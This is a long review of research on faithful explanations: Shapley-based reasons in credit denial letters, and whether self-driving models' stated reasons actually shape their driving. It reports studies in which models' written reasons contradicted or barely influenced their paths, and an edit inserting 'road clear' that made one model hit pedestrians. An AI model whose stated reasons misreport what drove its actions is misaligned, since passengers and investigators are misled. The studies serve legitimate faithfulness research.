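When a machine-learning model refuses a loan, the lender still has to turn a score into a few short phrases in a letter. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, published a procedure for the central part of this work. All six authors worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. A lender that uses it would go through seven steps:

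1. Store the applicant's features as the model received them.
2. Group the features that measure the same thing.
3. Choose an approved reference case.
4. Compute how much each group contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's.
5. Rank the groups.
6. Translate the top groups into reasons that the applicant can read.
7. Send the letter.

Nair and colleagues deal with steps 2 to 5. A mistake at any one of the seven steps can leave the applicant with a false or useless reason.

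### Ten features, five groups

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, whose individual features followed the distributions in real credit bureau data. They trained a neural network on ten features to predict default within 18 months and refused anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. For six of the features, they constrained the network so that a worse value could never lower the predicted risk. The constraints did not reduce accuracy here. The constrained network had an AUC of 0.797 on test data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network.

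Before training, they rescaled the balances and reversed the sign of credit age, so that an increase in any of the six constrained features indicated a higher risk of default. Real lenders make similar changes, so the decision record needs both the raw and the transformed values. A letter-writing program that doesn't account for a reversed sign would treat the longest credit histories as the shortest.

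The ten features measured only five things. For example, three of the features measured overdue payments, two by counting overdue accounts and one by totaling the amount past due. Nair and colleagues first computed a contribution for each feature separately. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 85.8%, the three largest contributions came from one count of overdue accounts (1.85 in log odds), the amount past due (1.71) and credit age (1.57). A letter giving two reasons based on these figures would have cited overdue payments twice and left out her short credit history.

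They then treated each group as a single feature and switched all its values together. The next table shows the results for her and for a second applicant, whose risk was 29.4%.

| Group | Applicant at 85.8% risk | Applicant at 29.4% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdue payments | 4.48 | 0 |
| Credit age | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0 | 1.17 |
| Balances | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Utilization | −0.02 | 0.02 |
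| Total gap to the reference | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Grouping matters more as models grow. The Taiwanese credit-card model that Lin and Wang retrained 100 times had 79 features, made from only 23 original variables. Lin and Wang had turned each category, such as "two months late in August", into its own yes-or-no feature, which spread a customer's repayment record over dozens of features.

Grouping features can hide a reason for denial, because a group's contribution is the sum of its features' contributions. If a high balance raises an applicant's risk by 2 and a high credit limit lowers it by 2, the group contributes nothing and the balance does not appear in the denial letter. The lender also chooses the groups, and can move an awkward reason down the ranking by splitting its group in two. It should therefore define the groups before it scores any applicants.

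### Which approved applicant?

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best possible value of every feature. The researchers consider a percentile, such as the median, more reasonable. They also describe using the closest point at which the applicant would pass, or the closest point she could reach by changing only the features she can influence. Their calculation works with any of these. In their demonstration, they set every feature to its 75th percentile, which gave an imaginary customer with a default risk of 1.6%.

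The imaginary customer used as the reference is far from the 25% threshold. In log odds, the applicant at 29.4% missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure explains her whole gap of 3.24 from the imaginary customer, almost fifteen times as much. Credit age comes first because the imaginary customer has a far longer credit history than she does. People who were only just approved may have histories as short as hers. If so, credit age would not explain why she was denied and they were not.

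Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue for a reference close to the threshold. A denial notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. One of the two comparisons in the official commentary on Regulation B also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A close reference shows the applicant where she fell short of qualifying, rather than how she differs from an ideal customer. Such a reference seems right for a letter to an applicant, and the Wells Fargo procedure allows it.

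A tree model's scores move in steps, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step can get scores that differ by a fixed amount, however similar the applicants are. Nair and colleagues think nobody could justify a decision based on that difference to an applicant. They concede that the steps may be small in a model that combines many trees.

Many approved people score close to the threshold, so a lender must still choose which of them to compare a refused applicant with. In their October 2026 simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure) compared each refused applicant either with 50 narrowly approved people drawn at random or with the 50 who most often landed in the same end branches of the model's trees as the applicant. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by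 replacing it with the true risk formula they had written into the simulation, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. Replacing one boosted-tree program with another changed it for 3% to 6%.

The applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilization shows the mechanism most clearly. Her leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit when she was compared with her closest matches instead of randomly drawn references. All 50 of the matches also had a late payment, against 54% of the random references, so her late payment set her apart less. By the true risk formula, both her delinquency and her use of credit made her riskier than people with otherwise identical records. A two-reason letter based on the close matches would have listed both. One based on the random references would have left out revolving credit, because their average utilization was also 53%.

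Sudjianto and Burakov picked her as an extreme case, so her example doesn't prove that close matches are better in general. They leave the choice to the lender. A notice has room for up to four reasons, so a lender could compute both rankings and list the reasons that rank highest in either, provided it adopts that rule in advance. A small lender may have few references to choose from. When Sudjianto and Burakov split 9,443 real home-equity credit records into samples, only 45 to 76 people in each reference sample fell within the narrow passing band.

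*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) proposes explaining a boosted-tree model's score by retrieving one real, accepted applicant for comparison. The method accounts exactly for the difference between the two applicants' scores, tree by tree. The lender has approved this person's combination of features, which it may not have done for a customer assembled from percentiles. But a search that includes hypothetical records may find an easier route to approval than any past applicant offers.

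### When two factors count only together

Once the lender chooses its groups and reference, it computes the Shapley values and names the factors with the largest ones. Shanklin and colleagues use an invented example to show that this can leave out the factors an applicant most needs to hear about. A short credit history and high utilization together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the file. An applicant with all four problems has log odds of default 9.5 higher than a reference with none.

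The Shapley calculation divides the joint 4 equally, so history and utilization get 2 each, less than delinquency or inquiries. A letter giving two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference. Clearing up the delinquency alone would leave her at 6.5, and removing the inquiries alone would leave her at 7, so neither change would get her the loan. Correcting the utilization figure alone would, because it would remove the whole joint effect and bring her down to 5.5. A longer history would do the same. The letter omits both of these factors, so if the utilization figure is a credit bureau's mistake, as in the $12,000 car loan, nothing in the letter would prompt her to check it.

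Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score can also fail, as a counterexample from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose either a short history or high utilization is enough to trigger the penalty of 4, and having both adds nothing. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the other in place, so neither correction alone changes the score.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Effect of correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both factors | Effect of correcting it alone, if either triggers the penalty |
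| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, so an applicant can't tell from them whether correcting her utilization would help a lot or not at all. The single corrections differ between the cases, but they don't add up to the gap of 9.5 because they count the joint effect twice in the first case and omit it in the second. A lender that ranked by single corrections in the second case would never mention history or utilization, even in a four-reason letter, although together they account for the largest part of her score. If the cutoff were 3 instead of 6, she could correct everything in that letter and still be refused.

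The law doesn't settle which ranking is right. Shapley values are suitable if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score, a reading that Regulation B neither requires nor rules out. The purpose of the notice partly supports a different approach. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the explanation given when the duty was new, that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". For an applicant looking for a deficiency to correct, single corrections are more useful in the first case and Shapley values in the second.

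A lender can avoid the worst of this by keeping the Shapley ranking and adding to the letter any factor whose correction alone would have led to approval. Finding these factors needs no further computation, because the lender has already run the model with each group replaced on its own to compute the Shapley values. This would add history and utilization in the first case and remove nothing in the second. The method fails only when more factors qualify than the letter has room for.

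### Commercial tools on 3,000 refusals

Lenders often buy software for these calculations. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, is the most detailed public test of such software. The researchers used 2009 to 2017 records from a leading US credit bureau to train several models, from a logistic regression with few features to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds. They counted a predicted default risk above 10% as a refusal and selected 3,000 refused credit-card applicants. Five companies then identified the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers did the same with four tools they built from free SHAP and LIME software.

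Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features really explain the refusal, the model should refuse the matching applicants as well. In the second, they changed the four features for the better and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models:

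| How the tool chose four features | Matching applicants whom the model approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals that became approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest positive SHAP values (four tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than chance on the complex models. They did much better on the logistic regression, where the share of approved matches was 18%, compared with 27% for random features, and their features lowered the predicted risk more than the SHAP tools' features did. This makes sense because LIME fits a linear model, and logistic regression is linear in log odds.

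Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked features by absolute size, ignoring the sign. With these tools, the model approved 15% to 24% of the matching applicants. A factor that counted strongly in an applicant's favour can reach the top of such a list, and the lender would then give it as a reason for refusing her. The letter would be wrong because of one ranking setting, even if the Shapley values were accurate.

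The matching test has the same weakness as the AXE measure, since a feature that the model ignores can pass if it is closely correlated with one that the model uses. The researchers therefore repeated the second test, replacing each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. The features named by the four tools that used positive SHAP values beat these substitutes every time, and those named by the LIME tools did so in 56% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the better tools find features that matter to the model, though it can't show that they find the four that matter most.

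Even good tools picked different features. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two tools that used positive SHAP values had an average of 1.8 out of four features in common. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 categories, such as loan balance or mild delinquency, the overlap rose to 2.3. Two lenders with the same model and good tools could therefore send the same applicant letters that differ in nearly half their reasons.

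The researchers also asked for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, which reversed 80% of the refusals. For the boosted trees, they proposed an average of 62 changes per applicant, which reversed 36%. One tool reversed 98%, but it needed 235 changes per applicant. Many proposals also went beyond anything the researchers had seen people achieve in twelve months. Some refusals were hard to reverse because the applicants were far above the 10% cutoff. Also, in a model with hundreds of features, each one usually has little effect, so changing a few of them seldom reverses the decision.

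### From a factor to a phrase

Blattner and colleagues did not test how lenders translate features into the reasons they print, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features and few of the companies offered a translation service. Lenders said they choose the final reasons through a complex mixture of analysis and judgement that must also account for rules outside the model. Software usually does the translation, but someone at the lender has to decide which phrase goes with which feature. Broad phrases are tempting because they are easy to read, reveal little to competitors, and carry less regulatory risk if they come from the official sample form.

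The reasons in a denial notice can also be wrong. America's Credit Unions gives the example of a lender that accepts references from banks but not from finance companies. If it refuses someone for lack of bank references, it must give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who reads the broader phrase might reapply with more references from finance companies, which the lender would also disregard. CFPB (2023) took the same position in its withdrawn circular on checklist reasons.

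A phrase can mislead even when it names the right factor. The applicant with the serious delinquency in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation had a credit history of 294 months, or more than 24 years. File age was still her second-largest disadvantage, at 0.40, when she was compared with the randomly drawn references, whose histories averaged 81 months. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that heavy use of credit was less alarming in a young file than in an old one. A letter that gave her "length of credit history" would be faithful to the model, and US law doesn't require the lender to add whether the history was too long or too short. She would almost certainly assume it was too short. Nair and colleagues would prevent this by constraining the model so that a longer history could never count against anyone.

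Grouping features causes a related difficulty. A large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the balance was too high, the limit too low or the utilization too high, yet the lender has to choose a phrase for the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov compared this applicant with her closest matches and found that she had a similar credit limit but about twice the balance, which points to utilization. The lender would have to make that comparison for every letter, since another applicant with the same contribution might have a low limit instead.

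Printing the figures on the denial notice would solve much of this. The car buyer would have seen the bureau's error at once if the notice had listed "credit utilization of 85%, based on a card limit of $4,000", and "length of credit history: 24 years" would at least prompt a phone call. The lender has both figures in its decision record, and Regulation B's minimum requirements don't stop it from printing them.

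We can't tell from these studies how often the letters lenders actually send are vague or wrong. Nair and colleagues worked with simulated customers, Blattner and colleagues stopped at the list of features, and the home-equity data contain no notices. An auditor with access to a lender's files could find out by checking a random sample of letters against their decision records. She would have to recompute the reasons and check whether the printed phrases describe the top groups. She would also need the letter as the applicant received it, since a template can cut off the fourth reason even when the earlier steps were done correctly.

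## Self-driving cars that state their reasons

A self-driving car plans a new path several times a second, whereas a lender has weeks to turn a score into reasons. The car's reasons have to come from the driving system itself or from a second program running beside it. In both cases, a passenger who reads "slowing for a pedestrian" can check whether a pedestrian is there, but not whether the car slowed because of her. To find out, researchers trace what information reaches the car's controls, then alter that information to see whether the car drives differently.

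### From the camera to the steering

An older design uses a captioner, a program that describes the car's actions after the driving system has chosen them. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained one neural network to drive and another to write the captions. The driving network takes the last four frames from a dashboard camera, gives some regions of the image more weight than others, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. The captioner receives these two outputs and features of the image, and writes, for example, that the car is slowing because the light ahead is red. The driving network doesn't receive the caption, so the car would drive the same way without the captioner.

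Kim and colleagues made the driving and captioning networks attend to the same parts of the image. This makes a caption about something the driving network ignored less likely, but captions can still give false reasons. If the driving network attends to a region that contains a red light and a stopped car, the captioner can name either. The training data can't be used to check which is right, because they cover 77 hours of human driving, with explanations from annotators who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. A caption that resembles theirs is plausible because a person would have given it, but the network may have reacted to something else.

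In a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model, the text comes before the path and can influence it. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then outputs the path as a series of coded movements, each of which can depend on every word before it. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, such as an instruction to nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A separate path generator then uses the model's internal representation of the sentence and the camera images. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also reports testing its model on a real vehicle. *ORION* (2025) describes a third arrangement, in which a language model answers questions about the scene and then produces a planning token, a list of numbers that another network uses to generate the path without receiving the sentences themselves.

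In all these models the text can affect the path, but the path generator also receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and the route. It may have learned to rely on those and ignore the text.

A rule-based planner avoids this uncertainty. It proposes several paths, rejects the unsafe ones, scores the rest and picks the best, so a log of its calculation contains the actual reasons for the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that driverless fleets already in service run such planners. A company that uses one could take its messages to passengers directly from the log.

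Gao and colleagues instead use such planners to produce training data for a driving VLA. They ran three planners in simulation and converted each log into a short text giving the scene, the rule or safety limit in force, the options considered and the decision. They then trained a language model on 77,558 examples to write this text followed by the path. With three cameras, the model's paths were an average of 0.26 metres from the planner's over three seconds, compared with 0.47 metres for a model trained on paths alone. The share of badly wrong paths was 6.4%, compared with 8.3%.

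In every training example, the planner produces the text and the path from the same calculation. The trained model generates both without the planner, and it could have learned to predict each separately from the images. More accurate paths show that training on the planner's reasons helps, but not that the car's path depends on the reasons it displays. Testing that requires changing only the text and checking whether the path changes.

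### Changing the reasons and watching the path

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST published such a test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They adapted the editing experiments on language models to AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited version, while keeping the camera images, the car's recent motion, the driving instructions and the random seed the same. AutoVLA and ORION were tested on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

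Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with dots and line breaks of the same length. In the other three, a language model rewrote the decision as a different one, a fixed template negated it, or the researchers replaced it with a decision from another scene. An instruction to stop for a pedestrian might become an instruction to carry on because the road is clear.

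A model may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths at corresponding moments. For comparison, Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres depending on the model. For Alpamayo-1.5, a rewritten decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That difference is 19.46% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved this model's path, the largest percentage for any change of content. The table gives all the results as percentages of the blanking effect.

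| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 |

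AutoVLA and ORION reacted much more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning, probably because they had always had some text in that position during training and a blank or a row of dots was unfamiliar. Rewriting ORION's decision to mean something different had no more effect than rewording it. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to negated or borrowed ones, which suggests that it reacted to particular phrasings. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of content. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but had a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs, so the difference seems to come from training.

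The percentages compare each edit with blanking the cameras, which is about as severe a disturbance as a driving system can suffer, so a fifth of that effect is not trivial. By the end of the path, the rewritten decision had moved Alpamayo-1.5 further than the paraphrase had, by 2.1 metres. The test may understate how much an ordinary, true sentence contributes, because the edited sentences contradicted what the cameras showed, and a sensible driving system should resist a false sentence to some degree. Comparing the edits with each other gives firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on the effect of blanking the cameras. If a model reacts more to dots than to a reversed decision, the meaning of its reasons can't have much influence on how it drives.

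### Taking the truck out of the picture

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on the scene. They took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera image. The image-editing model they used fills in the background and also removes shadows, reflections and glare. They discarded cases where the red glow of a removed car's taillights remained on the road. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not include ORION because few DriveLM scenes contain a single object that could be removed this way.

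Each model then wrote new reasoning and a new path from the edited images. None of the new texts cited the missing object, so the models weren't just repeating stock reasons. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occur.

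They did count mismatches in unedited scenes. When a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, so their stated directions predicted their paths about as well as a coin toss. ORION stated a direction too rarely to count.

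Judging the Alpamayo models by where their paths end may be harsh, because a car that moves around a parked truck and then returns to its lane ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. The typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only one centimetre apart. This is consistent with small movements of this kind, but also with sentences that had no connection with the steering.

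### How AutoVLA can match words it barely uses

AutoVLA's path nearly always agrees with its text about left and right, but hardly changes when someone alters the text. Both results make sense if the text and the path have a common cause, such as the driving instruction and camera images that AutoVLA receives. If the instruction is to turn left at a junction, the model outputs text stating that it will turn left and a path that bends left. When a researcher changes the text to "turn right", the instruction and images still indicate a left turn, and the path still bends left. On DriveLM, the typical endpoints of its left and right paths were about seven metres apart, so many of these cases were probably full turns already determined by the route.

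This account of AutoVLA is an inference, but experiments on ORION support the same explanation for that model. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, tested ORION in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. ORION's written intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched its plan in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's intention matched its plan in as few as 13% of cases in one type of scene. Judged by agreement alone, ORION would have seemed the more faithful model.

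The researchers then replaced ORION's text and found that the text influenced the driving, but not through its meaning. On an empty road, they tried several handwritten texts that called for braking and one that called for acceleration. Only the one calling for acceleration made the car brake more than usual. Next they took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 82% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it in 81% of the steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" in place of the whole text nearly doubled the effect, to 0.85 metres.

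Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, slowed down when the researchers inserted a sentence about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than in the same drive without the sentence. An invented pedestrian reduced the distance by 15 metres. The model also planned to go slightly further when the text was an instruction to accelerate. These effects are much larger than those in the KAIST study, partly because the researchers inserted the false text at every step, so the small changes accumulated. Alpamayo-1.5 was also driving in a simulator unlike the real roads it had trained on, which probably weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as upper limits.

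Together, the two studies suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons affect the car's speed but reveal little about which way it will steer. Such a reason isn't a faithful explanation of a swerve, even if it had some effect on the path. A model's words can also match its actions without influencing them, as ORION's do. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between words and actions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It proposes checking every stage, from what the model observed through each step of its reasoning to the final action.

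### Driving well without looking

The idea that a driving model's reasons may be a by-product predates these experiments. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) call it the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving situations, each with camera images, the path the human driver took, and an explanation that GPT-4.1 wrote from the facts of the scene. Models trained on it also received text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. They trained versions of the same model with some of these elements missing and scored their driving out of 100.

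| What the model had in training and use | Match with the human driver's path | Score when driving in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images, reasoning, and text on motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, and text on motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Text on motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model without visual input or reasoning performed as well as the complete one. The scores cover three seconds of driving, during which a car mostly continues its earlier motion, so a model can score well by extending that motion. The text about speed and position makes this shortcut easy to learn.

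Manalu and colleagues describe the study as open to the objection that a model trained without reasoning simply learns another way to drive, which would tell us little about whether a model that has reasons uses them. But Song and colleagues also edited the complete model's reasoning, replacing its decision with an incompatible one from a different scene. Its score against the human driver's path went from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movements, so that a merge from the left looked like a merge from the right. In every case the researchers inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for a left turn, based on the images, and then steered right.

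Reinforcement learning that rewarded both accurate paths and reasoning written in the required form didn't help. This makes sense because the model can earn the reward for accurate paths just as easily through the shortcut. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning aimed at making its words and actions agree, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests its text affected its plans three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1's did. The hypothesis therefore describes what ordinary training tends to produce, not a limit on driving VLAs.

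### Binding the path to the decision

Several projects in 2026 tried to link a car's stated reasons to its driving. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) started from MindDrive, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model whose stated decision about speed contradicted its planned path in 66.4% of recorded test frames. The decision was wrong in 71% of these conflicts, compared with 13% for the path. A passenger who read the decisions would have been misled about a car that was mostly planning sensibly.

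Commit2Drive limits the decision to stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating, with a target such as the speed to reach. A simple rule can classify any path as one of these four decisions. For example, a path counts as slowing if the speed drops by more than one metre per second and the car doesn't stop. The path generator receives the decision as a code that contains no other information from the language model.

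The training data matter even more than the code. If each scene comes with only one decision and one path, the model can learn the path from the scene and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed a path for every safe and legal decision in each scene, so that the model has to use the decision to get the path right. Without these extra paths, the mismatch in one of their comparisons rose from 2% to 25%.

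Commit2Drive's decision contradicted its planned path in 0.4% of cases on the same recorded frames used to test MindDrive. When the researchers forced a different decision on each system, Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This is strong evidence that Commit2Drive's decision determines its path. Commit2Drive also drove slightly better, scoring 78.5 against 73.2 for MindDrive on the researchers' own equipment.

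But the car doesn't always carry out the plan. It makes a new one at every step, and in simulated driving its motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The link also covers only the decision, not the reason. If Commit2Drive outputs "slow down because a cyclist is ahead", the test confirms the slowing but doesn't check the claim about the cyclist.

### Letting only checkable facts change the path

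In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left an existing driving system unchanged and had a separate vision-language model fill in a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the free width of the road. Fixed rules then reject any planned path that contradicts the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. Whenever the rules change the car's path, the system can name the fact that caused the change.

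On a set of difficult scenes, this raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. Replacing a bad path with almost any other might help, so the researchers built a control that switched to the system's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to +4.2, so the benefit of the facts remains uncertain. With perfect facts taken from maps and annotations, the margin over the corresponding control was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

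The stated facts were often wrong. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the fact behind the change matched the simulator in only 40% of them. An explanation that cites a wrong fact can still be faithful to how the car decided. If the sheet lists a red light when the light is green, "the car stopped because its fact sheet listed a red light" is faithful, but "the car stopped because the light was red" is false. An investigator can use the first statement to find the fault, and a passenger who hears the second and sees a green light will at least know that something is wrong.

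Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components without specifying how to use them. One component changed its choice in more than a third of the frames when the researchers removed the facts, so it was using them, but neither drove better with them. Nobody could tell which fact had caused which change. The explicit rules have a drawback too, because in a later version of the system, a rule that kept the car within the stated free distance lowered the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2 when mistaken distances made the car stop early.

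A closer link between a car's stated reasons and its steering can also be dangerous. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 normally stopped for every obstacle. When they replaced its reasoning with the statement that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. If a car's reasons affect its steering, a mistake in them can cause a crash, whereas a mistake in ORION's reasons would only mislead the reader. Jain and colleagues' design reduces this risk because their facts can only remove or shorten paths that the driving system has proposed. If the facts omit a pedestrian, the car drives as it would have without the facts.

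### What to tell the passenger, and when

A driving VLA produces far more reasons than anyone can read. Commit2Drive takes about 260 milliseconds per step on a consumer graphics card, so it makes nearly four decisions a second, while a passenger needs a second or two to read a short sentence. Nguyen and colleagues also report that Alpamayo's text sometimes switches between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. A display that always showed the latest sentence would flicker and contradict itself, so some part of the system has to decide when to show a message.

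Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, propose that the car speak when it acts against the passenger's request. In their simulated taxi, the passenger can ask the car to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, classifies each request as one of these three and asks the passenger to confirm it. The model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but it mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request to drive carefully.

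At each step, a second call to the language model compares the request with the car's action and the surroundings. The model is instructed to request an explanation only if the car is clearly delaying or contradicting the request for a safety reason, such as slowing down after the passenger asked it to hurry. Smooth braking during a careful ride does not need an explanation. If one is needed, a third call writes one or two friendly sentences that name the most important safety factor within 50 metres. In one example, the taxi slows although the passenger asked for speed, and the explanation given is that a traffic light is coming up.

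The rule suits passengers' needs, because people want a reason most when a car does the opposite of what they expected. It still let through some messages about tiny speed changes, which Braoui and colleagues considered of little value. It would also need an addition for passengers who have made no request but want to know why the car has just braked hard. Braoui and colleagues judged the messages without involving any passengers, so the study can't show how passengers would react to them.

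The content of the messages is less convincing than their timing. A separate network drives the taxi, and the language model then receives the network's action and picks a nearby factor that would justify it. This is the same design as the captioner, with more fluent sentences. In another published example, the taxi accelerates during a careful ride, and the explanation given is that it wants to merge smoothly with the traffic ahead. The simulated road has one lane in each direction and the taxi can't change lanes, so there was probably nothing to merge into.

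Braoui and colleagues could check their messages quite easily because their driving network uses only eight numbers, including the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front, and the distance and colour of the next traffic light. Suppose the taxi slows 40 metres before a red light and 12 metres behind a slower car, and the message names the light. The system can run the driving network again as if the light were green. If the taxi would still have slowed, the car in front was enough to make it slow, and the message should mention it. This check takes a fraction of a second. With camera images, it would require erasing objects from several video streams. Manalu and colleagues did this, and they corrected many of the outlines by hand.

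For a car that drives from camera images, the safest message is therefore what it is about to do, provided that the developers have tied the plan to the decision, as Zhang and colleagues did, and that the car keeps to the plan for a few seconds. However, the research reviewed in *When2Talk* suggests that passengers benefit more from hearing why. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, describes an evaluation in which people found explanations that pointed to whole objects more persuasive than ones that highlighted pixels, and adding text increased their trust further.

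That trust does not depend on the reason being faithful. Passengers can recognise an error only when the stated reason conflicts with what they see through the window. If the car announces a pedestrian and the road is empty, they will notice. But if there is a pedestrian on the pavement and the car actually slowed because it was repeating its own recent motion, the message will look right, and they may expect the car to slow for the next pedestrian too.

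## Industrial robots that explain themselves to workers

When a robot arm slows or stops beside a worker, any of several programs may be the cause. A safety controller monitors the space around the robot and can override the other programs. A task planner works through the steps of the job, such as fetching a bracket and fastening it. Another program moves the joints. In some newer robots, this program is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions directly into movements. These programs store different information, so they support different explanations.

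| Program | What it stores | A faithful message | What someone still has to infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety controller | The rule that applied, the measured distance and the limit | "Stopped: object 0.3 m from the arm" | Whether the object is a person |
| Task planner | The goal, the current step and the conditions for the next one | "Waiting: tray sensor reads empty. Next: pick up bracket" | Whether the tray really is empty |
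| Learned policy | Sensor readings and the resulting movement | "Arm moving towards the left bin" | Why it is moving there |

### Rules, plans and learned movements

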